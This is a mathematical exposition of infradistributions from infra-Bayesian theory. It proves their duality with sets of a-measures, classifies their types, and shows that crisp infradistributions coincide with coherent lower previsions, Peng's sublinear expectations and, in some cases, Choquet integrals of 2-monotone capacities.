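Payoffs between 0 and 1 suit an agent whose utility has a minimum and a maximum. They also give the normalization a clear meaning, because the zero gamble is the worst possible gamble and the unit gamble is the best. Once payoffs can be any size, one could just as well require h(−1) = −1, and Appel concedes that the choice of normalization becomes more arbitrary. An unrestricted functional also contains information about payoffs outside [0,1], which an agent with bounded utility never needs.

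Appel accepted these drawbacks mainly because the operations for combining infradistributions work much better after the change. Appel had spent a month trying to make them work for gambles in [0,1] before giving up. The change also allows more generality, since probability theory takes expectations of gambles with payoffs outside [0,1] too. It makes the sets easier to handle, because they contain no signed measures and one finds a minimal point by lowering b as far as the set allows. Some time before the change, Appel had written that the two authors had changed their minds about three times on which upper completion to use, as new results favoured one or the other.

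A one-state example shows the kind of difficulty involved. Let h₁(x) = x and h₂(x) = min { 2x, 1 }. On [0,1], h₂ ≥ h₁, so the worst case over the two is x. If we extend each functional to all real numbers, making it as large as concavity and monotonicity permit, the formulas stay the same, but the worst case is now 2x when x is negative and 1 when x is above 1. Taking the worst case first and then extending it gives x everywhere. The order matters, so the [0,1] version is not just the unrestricted version applied to fewer gambles.

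The unrestricted version is the one used from here on, unless the text mentions payoffs in [0,1]. In full, an infradistribution is a set H of a-measures with these properties:

1. H is convex.
2. H is closed.
3. If (m, b) is in H and c ≥ 0, then (m, b + c) is in H.
4. The measures m that appear in H lie in a compact set.
5. Some pair in H has b = 0, some pair has λ + b = 1, and no pair has λ + b < 1.

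### The duality theorem

An infradistribution can equivalently be defined as a functional h that assigns a value to every bounded continuous gamble. This functional must be monotone, concave and Lipschitz continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. If the space of states is not compact, h must also meet a condition that replaces the requirement that the measures concentrate on a common region. For every ε > 0 there must be a compact region such that, if two gambles agree on it, h assigns them values that differ by at most ε times the largest difference between their payoffs.

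The duality theorem states that the two definitions describe the same objects. Each set H yields exactly one functional, and each functional comes from exactly one set:

h(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H }

H = { (m, b) : b ≥ sup over f of [h(f) − m(f)] }

The second formula, which *LBIT Proofs 1* derives for the unrestricted version, puts a pair in H exactly when its value on every gamble f is at least h(f). The values that a pair assigns to gambles form a hyperplane, and H contains the hyperplanes that never pass below the graph of h. Minimal points are the hyperplanes that would pass below the graph if lowered any further.

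Take the functional h(f) = min { E(f), 1 } on the two states of a coin. To recover its set, we need the largest value of

min { E(f), 1 } − m(f)

over all gambles f. Suppose m gives different masses to heads and tails. Gambles that pay t on heads and −t on tails have E(f) = 0, but m(f) is t times the difference between the masses, so a suitable t makes the expression as large as we like. No finite b is then big enough. Hence m must be λ times the fair coin, and the expression becomes min { e, 1 } − λe, where e = E(f). If λ is above 1, this grows without limit as e falls. If λ is between 0 and 1, it is largest at e = 1, where it equals 1 − λ. The set is therefore

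H = { (λP, b) : 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 and b ≥ 1 − λ },

with P the fair coin. In the other direction, the lowest value that H gives to f is the minimum of λE(f) + 1 − λ over λ from 0 to 1. This expression is linear in λ, so its minimum is at one of the ends, where it equals 1 or E(f). We are back at min { E(f), 1 }.

The general proof that H can be recovered from h uses a separation argument like the one for the lower envelope theorem. Suppose (m, b) lies outside H. Since H is closed and convex, there are a gamble g and a number t such that m(g) + tb is below m′(g) + tb′ by at least a fixed positive amount for every (m′, b′) in H. The number t cannot be negative, because H contains pairs with arbitrarily large constants. If t is positive, dividing by it gives a gamble f = g/t for which m(f) + b < h(f). If t is 0, then m(g) is below every m′(g) by a fixed amount. A large enough multiple f of g makes this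 gap bigger than b, so again m(f) + b < h(f). In both cases the formula excludes (m, b).

Starting from a functional h, we have to check that the formula yields only a-measures. Setting f = 0 gives b ≥ h(0) = 0, so constants are nonnegative. If m had a negative part, some gamble f ≥ 0 would have m(f) < 0. The values of f, 2f, 3f and so on under the pair would then fall steadily and eventually drop below h, which monotonicity keeps at 0 or above. Lipschitz continuity bounds the total mass λ in a similar way. If h changes by at most K per unit of payoff, then h(−c) ≥ −Kc for a sure loss of c. The pair gives this loss the value b − λc, which is below −Kc for large c if λ > K.

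We still have to show that we can recover h from the set. For each gamble f, we need a pair whose value equals h(f) at f and is nowhere below h. Because h is concave and continuous, a supporting hyperplane to its graph at f provides such a pair, at least when there are finitely many states.

For spaces that are not compact, this last step of the proof in *LBIT Proofs 1* has a gap. It relies on the claim that every continuous linear functional on the bounded continuous gambles comes from a countably additive measure, which is false on the natural numbers. Let h(f) be the lower limit of f(n) as n grows. This h is monotone, concave, normalized and Lipschitz continuous, but it does not come from any set of a-measures. Let fₙ pay 0 on the numbers up to n and 1 on all larger numbers, so that h(fₙ) = 1 for every n. Since h(0) = 0, the set would have to contain a pair with b below 1. The mass that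 this pair's measure puts on numbers above n shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the pair's value for fₙ approaches b, and h(fₙ) would be below 1 for large n.

The condition about compact regions excludes this functional, because the functional's value does not depend on a gamble's values on any finite set. Appel later acknowledged that the proof had used the wrong notion of continuity, and repaired the proof. The repaired theorem shows that, for functionals with Lipschitz constant 1, a slightly weaker form of the condition guarantees that a set of a-measures exists. Walley's theory needs no such condition, because its probabilities only have to be finitely additive. Appel also considered allowing finitely additive measures, to value discontinuous gambles, but expected them to complicate many of the proofs.

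### Classes of infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel distinguish several classes of infradistributions. Each class has two equivalent definitions, one in terms of the minimal points and one in terms of h. In the examples, E is again the expected value under a fair coin.

| Class | Every minimal point has | Condition on h | Example on a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | h(af) = a h(f), for a ≥ 0 | min { E(f), 2E(f) } |
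| 1-Lipschitz | λ ≤ 1 | \|h(f) − h(g)\| ≤ sup \|f − g\| | min { E(f), E(f)/2 + 1 } |
| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f), for a ≥ 0 | min { E(f), 1 } |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(f + c) = h(f) + c, for every number c | min { E(f), f(T) + 1/4 } |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(c + af) = c + a h(f), for a ≥ 0 and every c | lowest expected value with heads between 1/4 and 3/4 |
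| Sharp | λ = 1 and b = 0, and the minimal points are all the distributions on a compact set C of states | h(f) = min of f(x) over x in C | min { f(H), f(T) } |

A homogeneous infradistribution is a set of measures without constants. The one in the table counts expected losses double. Each minimal point of a cohomogeneous infradistribution describes a version of the casino game in which the toss goes ahead with probability λ and the player otherwise receives a consolation payment of 1. A C-additive infradistribution consists of probability distributions paired with constants, and a distribution with a larger constant needs a lower expected value to determine the worst case. In the table's example, "always tails" has a constant of 1/4, so it determines the worst case only when its expected value is more than 1/4 below that of the fair coin. The normalized casino example, with total masses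 of 4/3 and 2/3, belongs to none of these classes.

The conditions match because of the duality formula. For a measure m, the lowest constant that can accompany it is the least upper bound of h(f) − m(f) over all f. If this bound is infinite, m does not appear in H.

Suppose h is homogeneous. Multiplying f by a positive number multiplies h(f) − m(f) by the same number, so if this difference is positive for some gamble, it has no upper bound. Otherwise its largest value is 0, at f = 0. Every minimal point therefore has b = 0.

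Suppose instead that h is C-additive. Adding c to every payoff changes h(f) − m(f) by c(1 − λ), which can be as large as we like unless λ = 1. The weaker-looking condition that h(c) = c for every constant c is enough for this argument, so it is equivalent to C-additivity. That is no longer true for gambles in [0,1]. There the functional

min { E(f), 0.9 f(H) + 0.1 }

gives every constant c its own value, although one of its minimal points has total mass 0.9. For a gamble that pays 0 on heads and 0.5 on tails, its value is 0.1. Adding 0.5 to both payoffs raises this to 0.55, not 0.6.

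Cohomogeneity is homogeneity measured from a sure payment of 1 instead of 0. Let k(g) = h(1 + g) − 1. The condition on h states that k(ag) = a k(g). Writing f as 1 + g gives

h(f) − m(f) = k(g) − m(g) + 1 − λ,

and by the argument for homogeneity the largest value of k(g) − m(g) is either 0 or infinite. Hence b = 1 − λ.

The argument for total mass in the previous subsection, with K = 1, shows that a 1-Lipschitz h has λ ≤ 1 throughout. In all four cases the converse follows directly from the value m(f) + b, because taking the minimum over the set preserves the property. *LBIT Proofs 1* gives longer proofs for homogeneity and cohomogeneity. It assumes that a minimal point violates the condition and constructs a hyperplane separating that point from the graph of h, which shows that the point was not minimal.

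An infradistribution is crisp if it has any two of the properties homogeneity, cohomogeneity and C-additivity. These properties are equivalent to b = 0, λ + b = 1 and λ = 1, respectively, at every minimal point. Any two of these equations imply λ = 1 and b = 0, so the third also holds.

The functional conditions give the same result without reference to the sets:

- If h is homogeneous and C-additive, then h(c + af) = c + h(af) = c + a h(f), which is the condition for crispness.
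- If h is cohomogeneous and C-additive, the cohomogeneity condition becomes 1 + h(af) = 1 − a + a(1 + h(f)). This simplifies to h(af) = a h(f), so h is also homogeneous.
- If h is homogeneous and cohomogeneous, substitute g − 1 for f in the cohomogeneity condition to get h(1 − a + ag) = 1 − a + a h(g). By homogeneity, a h(g) = h(ag). For a > 0, ag can be any gamble, so h(c + f) = c + h(f) for every gamble f and every c = 1 − a below 1. For c ≥ 1, subtracting c from the gamble f + c gives h(f) = h(f + c) − c, which is the same equation. Hence h is also C-additive.

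Homogeneity and the 1-Lipschitz property together are also enough. They give b = 0 and λ ≤ 1, and normalization requires λ + b ≥ 1, so λ = 1.

Sharp infradistributions are the crisp ones in which the worst case can be any state in C, with no limits on the probabilities. The urn is crisp but not sharp, because the probability of red is fixed at 1/3. A sharp infradistribution is not a mixture of different crisp infradistributions, just as a distribution concentrated on a single state is not a mixture of different distributions. Suppose a mixture of crisp infradistributions, each with positive weight, yields all the distributions on C. For each state x in C, the mixture must contain the distribution that gives x probability 1. Mixing can produce that distribution only from copies of itself, so every component contains it. Since the components are convex and closed, each contains all the distributions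 on C. No component can contain anything else, because the mixture would then give some probability to states outside C, so all the components are the same.

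## Why crisp infradistributions and coherent lower previsions are the same objects

The minimal points of a crisp infradistribution have total mass 1 and constant term 0, so they are probability distributions. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat a crisp infradistribution as a compact convex set of distributions, and note that researchers in imprecise probability have studied such sets extensively. They say, without proof, that these sets correspond to Walley's lower previsions and to the mathematician Shige Peng's nonlinear expectations. If the state space is compact, a proof takes only a few lines. On other spaces the correspondence needs an extra condition, and even on compact spaces Walley's theory assigns values to some bets that infradistributions leave out.

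### The theorem

Let X be a compact metric space, meaning a space with a distance in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. Examples are a finite set, the interval [0,1] and, with a suitable distance, the set of all infinite sequences of coin tosses. Every continuous function on such a space is bounded, so it is a gamble. In this section, probability measures are countably additive, so probabilities add up even over an infinite sequence of disjoint events. A sequence of measures converges weakly if the expected value of every continuous gamble converges.

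For a functional h that assigns a number to every continuous gamble on X, the following are equivalent:

1. h is a crisp infradistribution.
2. h is a coherent lower prevision.
3. h is the lower expectation over a nonempty, convex, weakly closed set of probability measures.

Only one set of this kind yields a given h.

To show that the second statement implies the first, suppose L satisfies Walley's three axioms: L(f) ≥ inf f, positive homogeneity and superadditivity. By the earlier arguments, L is then constant-additive, monotone and concave. The table uses these properties to derive four more of the conditions in the definition of a crisp infradistribution.

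| Condition | Why L satisfies it |
|---|---|
| L(0) = 0 | L(0) = L(2 × 0) = 2L(0) |
| L(1) = 1 | L(0 + 1) = L(0) + 1 |
| Lipschitz continuous | if f and g differ by at most d, then f ≤ g + d, so L(f) ≤ L(g) + d, and the same holds with f and g exchanged |
| Crisp | L(c + af) = c + L(af) = c + aL(f), for a ≥ 0 |

The definition's remaining condition, about compact regions, holds trivially because X is itself compact.

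For the other direction, let h be a crisp infradistribution, so that h(c + af) = c + a h(f) for every c and every a ≥ 0.

1. Setting a = 0 gives h(c) = c. A gamble f always pays at least inf f, so monotonicity gives h(f) ≥ h(inf f) = inf f.
2. Setting c = 0 gives h(af) = a h(f).
3. Since h is homogeneous and concave, it is also superadditive.

These are Walley's axioms, and they guarantee coherence because the continuous gambles form a linear space.

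*Continuous Linear Representation of Coherent Lower Previsions* (Maaß, 2003) nearly states the crisp definition. It characterizes coherence on a linear space that contains the constants by monotonicity, positive homogeneity, superadditivity, constant-additivity and L(1) = 1. Replacing superadditivity with concavity, which is equivalent for a positively homogeneous functional, gives the conditions for a crisp infradistribution on a compact space.

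The same argument shows which axioms non-crisp infradistributions break. An infradistribution satisfies the first axiom exactly when it is C-additive. Step 1 above shows that C-additivity implies the axiom. For the converse, concavity together with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 gives h(c) ≤ c for every constant c outside [0,1]. The first axiom gives h(c) ≥ c, so h(c) = c there, and concavity then gives h(c) = c between 0 and 1 as well. The second axiom is homogeneity. With E again the expected value under a fair coin, min { E(f), 1 } breaks the first axiom because it values a sure 2 at 1. The C-additive example min { E(f), f(T) + 1/4 } breaks the second because it values a bet on heads at 1/4 and a bet four times as large also at 1/4.

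### The two sets

Both theories also attach a set to h. Let C be the set of probability measures P with E_P(f) ≥ h(f) for every continuous gamble f. By the duality formula, a pair (m, b) belongs to the infradistribution when b ≥ h(f) − m(f) for every f. If h is crisp and (m, b) belongs to the infradistribution, then m has total mass 1 and (m, 0) also belongs, so m is in C. The infradistribution therefore consists of the pairs (P, b) with P in C and b ≥ 0, and its minimal points are the pairs (P, 0).

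C is convex and weakly closed because mixtures and weak limits preserve each inequality E_P(f) ≥ h(f). The set of all probability measures on a compact metric space is weakly compact, so C is too.

Walley's set, C(L), consists of finitely additive probabilities defined on every subset of X. Each one gives the continuous gambles expected values that are linear, nonnegative for nonnegative gambles, and equal to 1 for the gamble 1. *A Short Proof of the Riesz–Markov Representation Theorem*, by Majer and Mantegazza, proves that on a compact metric space exactly one regular Borel measure gives the continuous gambles these expected values. A Borel measure is countably additive and assigns a probability to every event that can be built from open sets by countable unions, countable intersections and complements.

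Replacing each member of C(L) with its Riesz–Markov measure turns C(L) into C without changing the expected value of any continuous gamble, so by the lower envelope theorem, h is the lower expectation over C. The separation argument that proved Walley's sets unique also works with continuous gambles, so no other set of this kind gives the same h.

For an example with infinitely many states, suppose someone knows only that a number x between 0 and 1 has expected value 1/2. Walley's theory expresses this as a buying price of 1/2 for x and a buying price of −1/2 for −x. A package of these gambles and a sure payment has a straight-line payoff α + βx, and its price is the line's height at x = 1/2. The natural extension therefore sets the price of a gamble g to the greatest height at x = 1/2 among lines that never rise above g. For g = x², the line x − 1/4 is the highest at that point, so the price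 is 1/4.

The corresponding crisp infradistribution is the set of all probability measures with mean 1/2. The expected value of x² is 1/4 plus the variance of x, so the lower expectation is again 1/4, reached when x is certain to be 1/2. The upper expectation is 1/2, reached when x is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In Walley's theory, the line −x, which never rises above −x², gives a selling price of 1/2, equal to the upper expectation.

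### Payoffs between 0 and 1

Kosoy and Appel's original definition considers only gambles with payoffs in [0,1]. It is equivalent to the later definition for crisp infradistributions, but not for infradistributions in general.

Let h₀ be a crisp functional on the continuous gambles with payoffs in [0,1]. Given any continuous gamble f, choose M > 0 so large that every payoff of f lies between −M and M. The gamble f/(2M) + 1/2 then has payoffs in [0,1]. A crisp extension h must satisfy

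h(f) = 2M h₀(f/(2M) + 1/2) − M,

so at most one crisp extension exists. The choice of M makes no difference, because the gambles that two choices produce differ only by a positive factor and a constant, and h₀ respects both. To check that h is monotone and concave, choose one M for all the gambles in the inequality, and the inequality for h₀ carries over.

Suppose a gamble on the urn pays 10 on black, loses 10 on yellow and pays nothing on red. With M = 10, the rescaled payoffs are 1 on black, 0 on yellow and 1/2 on red. Their lower expectation is 1/6, so the value of the original gamble is 20 × 1/6 − 10 = −20/3. The urn formula gives the same value directly, as 2/3 × (−10).

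Walley's theory gives the same extension. Its general definition of coherence applies to any collection of gambles, including those with payoffs in [0,1], which do not form a linear space. According to *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018), coherence implies constant-additivity whenever the gambles involved belong to the collection. Any coherent extension of h₀ to all continuous gambles must therefore follow the formula above.

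Without crispness, h₀ can have several extensions. For example, E(f) and min { E(f), 1 } both extend the expected value under a fair coin. The crisp extension h is always the largest. To see this, suppose k is another infradistribution that extends h₀. For small enough t > 0, the gamble t f + (1 − t)/2 has payoffs in [0,1], so h and k have the same value on it. This value equals t h(f) + (1 − t)/2 because h is crisp, and is at least t k(f) + (1 − t)/2 because k is concave. Hence h(f) ≥ k(f).

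Appel uses the largest extension to embed the original infradistributions among the later ones. The problem with worst cases shown in the earlier one-state example cannot arise for crisp infradistributions, because the worst case over two crisp functionals is also crisp.

### Bets with discontinuous payoffs

Walley's theory allows a person to price any bounded gamble, continuous or not. Restricting the theorem to continuous gambles loses no coherent lower previsions, because every coherent lower prevision on a linear space extends to all gambles, as *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008) notes. But the extension may not be unique, and the smallest one can differ from what countable additivity implies.

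Let X be [0,1], and let h(f) = f(0) for every continuous gamble f. In infra-Bayesian terms, the set C has one member, the measure that puts all its mass on 0. Consider a bet that pays 1 if the state is 0 and nothing otherwise. Its payoff is discontinuous at 0, so an infradistribution leaves its value undefined. One can still ask what value for the bet follows from the values of h on continuous gambles.

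Natural extension gives the bet the highest price of any continuous gamble that never pays more than the bet does. Such a gamble pays at most 0 at every positive x, so by continuity it also pays at most 0 at x = 0. Its price is then at most 0, so the event {0} has lower probability 0. A continuous gamble that never pays less than the bet must pay at least 1 at x = 0, so the upper probability is 1.

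Countable additivity would instead force {0} to have probability 1. For each n, a continuous gamble that falls from 1 at 0 to 0 at 1/n shows that the interval [0, 1/n) has lower probability 1. These intervals shrink to {0}, and a countably additive probability that equals 1 on all of them must also equal 1 on their intersection. A probability that is only finitely additive can give {0} any value from 0 to 1. Miranda, de Cooman and Quaeghebeur, in *Finitely Additive Extensions of Distribution Functions and Moment Sequences*, suggest reading "all the mass is at 0" as "all the mass is within every neighbourhood of 0". In nonstandard analysis, the mass can be infinitesimally close to 0 without being at 0.

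A more familiar example of the same effect is an infinite sequence of coin tosses. Suppose someone is certain, for each n, that the first n tosses will all be tails. Under countable additivity, they must also be certain that heads will never appear, but under finite additivity alone, they can still give positive probability to heads appearing at some point.

Miranda and colleagues also have a general formula. For a gamble f, let f_*(x) be the highest number such that, for every smaller number t, f pays at least t throughout some neighbourhood of x. They call this the lower oscillation of f at x. It equals f(x) wherever f is continuous. If the prices of the continuous gambles come from a single probability measure μ on a compact metrizable space, the natural extension is

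N(f) = E_μ(f_*).

The lower probability of an event is then the probability of its interior, and the upper probability is the probability of its closure. On [0,1] this gives the following values.

| Measure | Event | Probability under the measure | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass at 0 | x = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All mass at 0 | x < 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform | x ≤ 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
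| Uniform | x is rational | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For measures on [0,1], Miranda and colleagues prove that the expected values of continuous gambles determine the expected value of f exactly when the set of points where f is discontinuous has probability 0. Under the uniform measure, they therefore determine the probability that x ≤ 1/2, since the payoff of a bet on that event jumps only at 1/2. They don't determine the probability that x is rational, because the payoff of that bet is discontinuous everywhere.

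For a credal set C, a finitely additive probability is consistent with the prices when it extends some member of C, so the natural extension of f is the smallest value of E_P(f_*) over P in C. Under complete ignorance about [0,1], this equals inf f, which is also the lowest expected value of f under countably additive measures. The discrepancy therefore does not come from imprecision in h, since it is absent here but present in the example with all the mass at 0, where h is precise.

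The literature is slightly inconsistent about how far the extension is unique. A lower semicontinuous gamble equals its own lower oscillation; a unit bet on an open event is an example. In *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz write that a finitely additive prevision on polynomials extends uniquely as far as these gambles, citing de Cooman and Miranda's 2008 paper and the 2014 book *Lower Previsions* by Troffaes and de Cooman. But Miranda and colleagues deny uniqueness there, and the open event x > 0 supports them. When all the mass is at 0, the event's interior has probability 0 and its closure has probability 1, which leaves its own probability undetermined. The abstract of de Cooman and Miranda (2008), *The F. Riesz Representation Theorem and Finite Additivity*, avoids this problem by making the weaker claim that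 Riesz's own extension to the lower semicontinuous gambles determines the finitely additive extensions. It determines them through their lower envelope, which many extensions can share.

The two theories still agree on every gamble to which both assign a value. Walley's theory also gives the countably additive answer if the assessments are the probabilities of all Borel events instead of the values of continuous gambles. According to Miranda, the natural extension to all events is then the inner measure, which assigns each event the highest probability of any Borel event it contains. The event {0} is a Borel event, so it keeps its probability of 1.

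### Spaces that are not compact

On the natural numbers every bounded function is continuous, so both theories consider the same gambles. They do not accept the same belief states, however. Let

h(f) = inf f.

This is the vacuous lower prevision, which represents complete ignorance about the number. It satisfies Walley's three axioms and has every property of a crisp infradistribution except the one about compact regions.

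Kosoy and Appel call this property compact almost-support, and the region it requires for a given ε is a compact ε-almost support. On the natural numbers, such a region would have to be finite. For any finite set K, the zero gamble agrees on K with the gamble that is 0 on K and −1 elsewhere. The two gambles never differ by more than 1, but their values under h are 0 and −1, so K is not an ε-almost support for any ε below 1.

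The corresponding requirement for a set of probability measures is tightness, which means that for every ε > 0, some compact region has probability at least 1 − ε under every measure in the set. Each probability measure on the natural numbers is tight because its tail probabilities shrink to 0, but the set of all such measures is not. Appel describes the requirement as ruling out excessive Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be expressed as probabilities.

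With this condition, the theorem extends to Polish spaces, the complete separable metric spaces used in the later definition. The crisp infradistributions on such a space are exactly the coherent lower previsions with compact almost-support, defined on the bounded continuous gambles. The functional part of the earlier proof still applies unchanged, but the set part needs an argument that the finitely additive probabilities in C(L) behave like countably additive ones.

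Let P be a member of C(L), and let K be a compact ε-almost support for L. Let φ be a continuous gamble with values between 0 and 1 that equals 0 on K. Then −φ agrees with the zero gamble on K, so L(−φ) ≥ −ε and therefore E_P(φ) ≤ ε.

Let f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … be continuous gambles whose payoffs fall to 0 in every state. By Dini's theorem they fall uniformly on the compact set K, so fₙ is at most ε on K for large n. We split fₙ into the part up to ε and the part above it. The first part has expected value at most ε. The second pays 0 on K and never more than sup f₁, so its expected value is at most ε sup f₁. Since ε is arbitrary, E_P(fₙ) tends to 0. The Daniell–Stone theorem then gives a countably additive measure under which every bounded continuous gamble has the same expected value as under P. By the bound on φ, this measure assigns at most ε to the region outside K, so the resulting set of measures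 is tight. By Prokhorov's theorem, a tight, weakly closed set is weakly compact.

Two coherent lower previsions on the natural numbers fail the condition in different ways. The vacuous one is a lower expectation over a set of countably additive measures, but that set is not tight. The other is the lower limit of f(n) as n grows, the earlier counterexample to the first duality proof. The probabilities in its credal set give every finite set probability 0, so none of them is countably additive.

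A bound on the expected value can restore tightness. Suppose we know only that the number of visitors to a shop tomorrow has an expected value of at most 10. By Markov's inequality, the probability of n or more visitors is at most 10/n. The numbers from 0 to 999 therefore have at least 99% of the probability under every distribution that satisfies the bound, and the set of these distributions is a crisp infradistribution.

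Another solution is to add a point at infinity to the natural numbers, which makes the space compact. Complete ignorance then becomes a sharp infradistribution. However, this allows fewer gambles, because a gamble is continuous on the enlarged space only if its payoffs converge as n grows, which rules out a bet that the number is even.

### Peng's expectations and other versions

Peng's theory comes from probability and mathematical finance, where it helps to value contracts when traders know only a range for a price's volatility. Peng's nonlinear expectations need only be monotone and map each constant to itself, so many of them are not crisp. Crisp infradistributions correspond to the sublinear expectations, which are upper expectations U, related to h by U(f) = −h(−f).

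| Crisp infradistribution h | Sublinear expectation U |
|---|---|
| if f ≤ g, then h(f) ≤ h(g) | if f ≤ g, then U(f) ≤ U(g) |
| h(c) = c | U(c) = c |
| h(af) = a h(f), for a ≥ 0 | U(af) = a U(f), for a ≥ 0 |
| h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g) | U(f + g) ≤ U(f) + U(g) |

Each line follows from the one beside it by changing signs, so on a compact space the sublinear expectations on the continuous gambles are the crisp infradistributions in another notation. This fails on the natural numbers, where sup f is a sublinear expectation but its conjugate, inf f, is the vacuous prevision, which the compact almost-support condition excludes. Kosoy and Appel's remark about Peng therefore needs the same qualification as their remark about Walley.

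Maaß lists the coherent risk measures of finance and the maxmin expected utility of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler as reinventions of coherent lower previsions. A coherent risk measure is a lower expectation with its sign reversed, and it gives the reserve that makes a position acceptable. For example, if someone will lose 90 when a black ball comes out of the urn, and the lower expectation of that position is −60, they need a reserve of 60.

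## Choquet capacities and what the probabilities of events leave out

The lower probabilities of all events determine some crisp infradistributions but not others. The theory of capacities, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1953, helps distinguish the two kinds. Assume for now that X is finite, so that every bet on an event has a continuous payoff and therefore a value in both infradistribution theory and the theory of lower previsions.

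### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity ν assigns a number to every event, with ν(∅) = 0, ν(X) = 1, and ν(A) ≤ ν(B) whenever A ⊆ B. The lower probabilities of any credal set form a capacity, which need not be additive. On the urn, for example, black and yellow each have lower probability 0, but black-or-yellow has 2/3.

A capacity is 2-monotone if, for all events A and B,

ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B).

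Rearranging the condition gives ν(A ∪ B) − ν(A) ≥ ν(B) − ν(A ∩ B). Adding the same states to a larger event must therefore raise its value at least as much as adding them to a smaller event inside it. For example, adding yellow to the empty event raises the lower probability by 0, while adding it to black raises it by 2/3. Squaring the probability of each event under a distribution also produces a 2-monotone capacity, as does applying any other convex function that maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1.

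There is a similar condition for three events:

ν(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B) + ν(C) − ν(A ∩ B) − ν(A ∩ C) − ν(B ∩ C) + ν(A ∩ B ∩ C).

The pattern continues for any number of events, and a capacity that satisfies all these conditions is called completely monotone. Probability distributions satisfy them all with equality.

The Choquet integral turns a capacity into a value for every gamble:

∫ f dν = min f + ∫ ν({f ≥ t}) dt, with t running from min f to max f.

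Here {f ≥ t} is the event that f pays at least t. The integral divides a gamble into horizontal layers, multiplies the thickness of each layer by the capacity of the event that the gamble reaches that layer, and adds the results. For example, one gamble on the urn pays 3 on red, 6 on black and 9 on yellow.

| Layer of payoff | Event on which the gamble reaches it | Lower probability | Contribution |
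|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | any colour | 1 | 3 |
| 3 to 6 | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2 |
| 6 to 9 | yellow | 0 | 0 |

The total is 5, which is also the price that natural extension gave this gamble.

The agreement follows from a general theorem. If ν is 2-monotone, the Choquet integral of f is the lowest expected value of f over all distributions P that dominate ν, meaning that P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

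One half of the proof does not need 2-monotonicity. If we replace ν with a distribution P, the formula gives the ordinary expected value E_P(f). If P dominates ν, then E_P(f) is at least the Choquet integral of f with respect to ν.

For the other half, we need a dominating distribution that attains the integral. Number the states from the highest payoff to the lowest, let Aᵢ contain the first i of them, and set

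P(xᵢ) = ν(Aᵢ) − ν(Aᵢ₋₁).

These numbers are nonnegative and sum to 1. P and ν agree on every Aᵢ, and the layers of f involve no other events, so E_P(f) equals the integral. To see that P dominates ν, take any event B and any state xᵢ in B. The events Aᵢ₋₁ and B ∩ Aᵢ have union Aᵢ and intersection B ∩ Aᵢ₋₁, so 2-monotonicity gives

P(xᵢ) ≥ ν(B ∩ Aᵢ) − ν(B ∩ Aᵢ₋₁).

Adding these inequalities over the states in B gives P(B) ≥ ν(B).

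Destercke and Dubois (2014) state in *Special Cases* that the corners of the set of dominating distributions are the distributions built this way, one for each ordering of the states. For the urn, the six orderings of the colours produce only two distributions, one with the undisclosed balls all black and the other with them all yellow. The set can have a huge number of corners when there are many states, but computing a lower expectation requires only the ordering that sorts the payoffs.

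### Which crisp infradistributions are Choquet integrals

Two gambles f and g are comonotone if, whenever f pays more in one state than in another, g pays at least as much in the first state as in the second. One ordering of the states then sorts both gambles, so by the proof above a single distribution is worst for both. The Choquet integral of f + g is therefore the sum of the integrals of f and g.

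Conversely, suppose a crisp infradistribution h satisfies h(f + g) = h(f) + h(g) for all comonotone gambles. Every gamble is a constant plus positive multiples of bets on nested events, as in the layers of the table, and bets on nested events are comonotone. So h must be the Choquet integral of its own lower probabilities. These are also 2-monotone. A bet on A plus a bet on B has the same payoff as a bet on A ∪ B plus a bet on A ∩ B, and the last two bets are comonotone, so

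ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) = h(bet on A + bet on B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B).

On a finite space, a crisp infradistribution comes from a 2-monotone capacity exactly when it is additive on comonotone gambles. *A complete characterization of normal cones and extreme points for p-boxes* (2022) calls comonotone additivity a well-known characterization of 2-monotone lower probabilities.

The condition concerns hedging. Comonotone gambles never offset each other as bets on black and yellow do, but under some crisp infradistributions combining them can still help.

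### Two belief states with the same lower probabilities

Suppose someone thinks the home team in a football match is at least twice as likely to win as to draw, and has no other opinion about the result. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The credal set contains every distribution with p₁ ≥ 2p₂. Call it the ratio set. Its corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2/3, 1/3, 0).

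Every distribution in the ratio set gives a draw probability of at most 1/3. The ceiling set, which contains all distributions with p₂ ≤ 1/3, is larger and has the additional corner (0, 1/3, 2/3). Every event has the same lower probability in both sets.

| Event | Lower probability, ratio set | Lower probability, ceiling set |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0 | 0 |
| Draw | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Win or draw | 0 | 0 |
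| Win or loss | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Draw or loss | 0 | 0 |

The upper probabilities match too, since each is 1 minus the lower probability of the opposite event. But the two sets give different lower expectations for the gamble (1, −2, 0), which pays 1 on a win and loses 2 on a draw. Its expected value, p₁ − 2p₂, is never negative in the ratio set, where its minimum is 0. In the ceiling set it falls to −2/3, at (0, 1/3, 2/3). If offered 0.1 to take the gamble, a maximin agent that can decline for a payoff of 0 would refuse under the ceiling set and accept under the ratio set.

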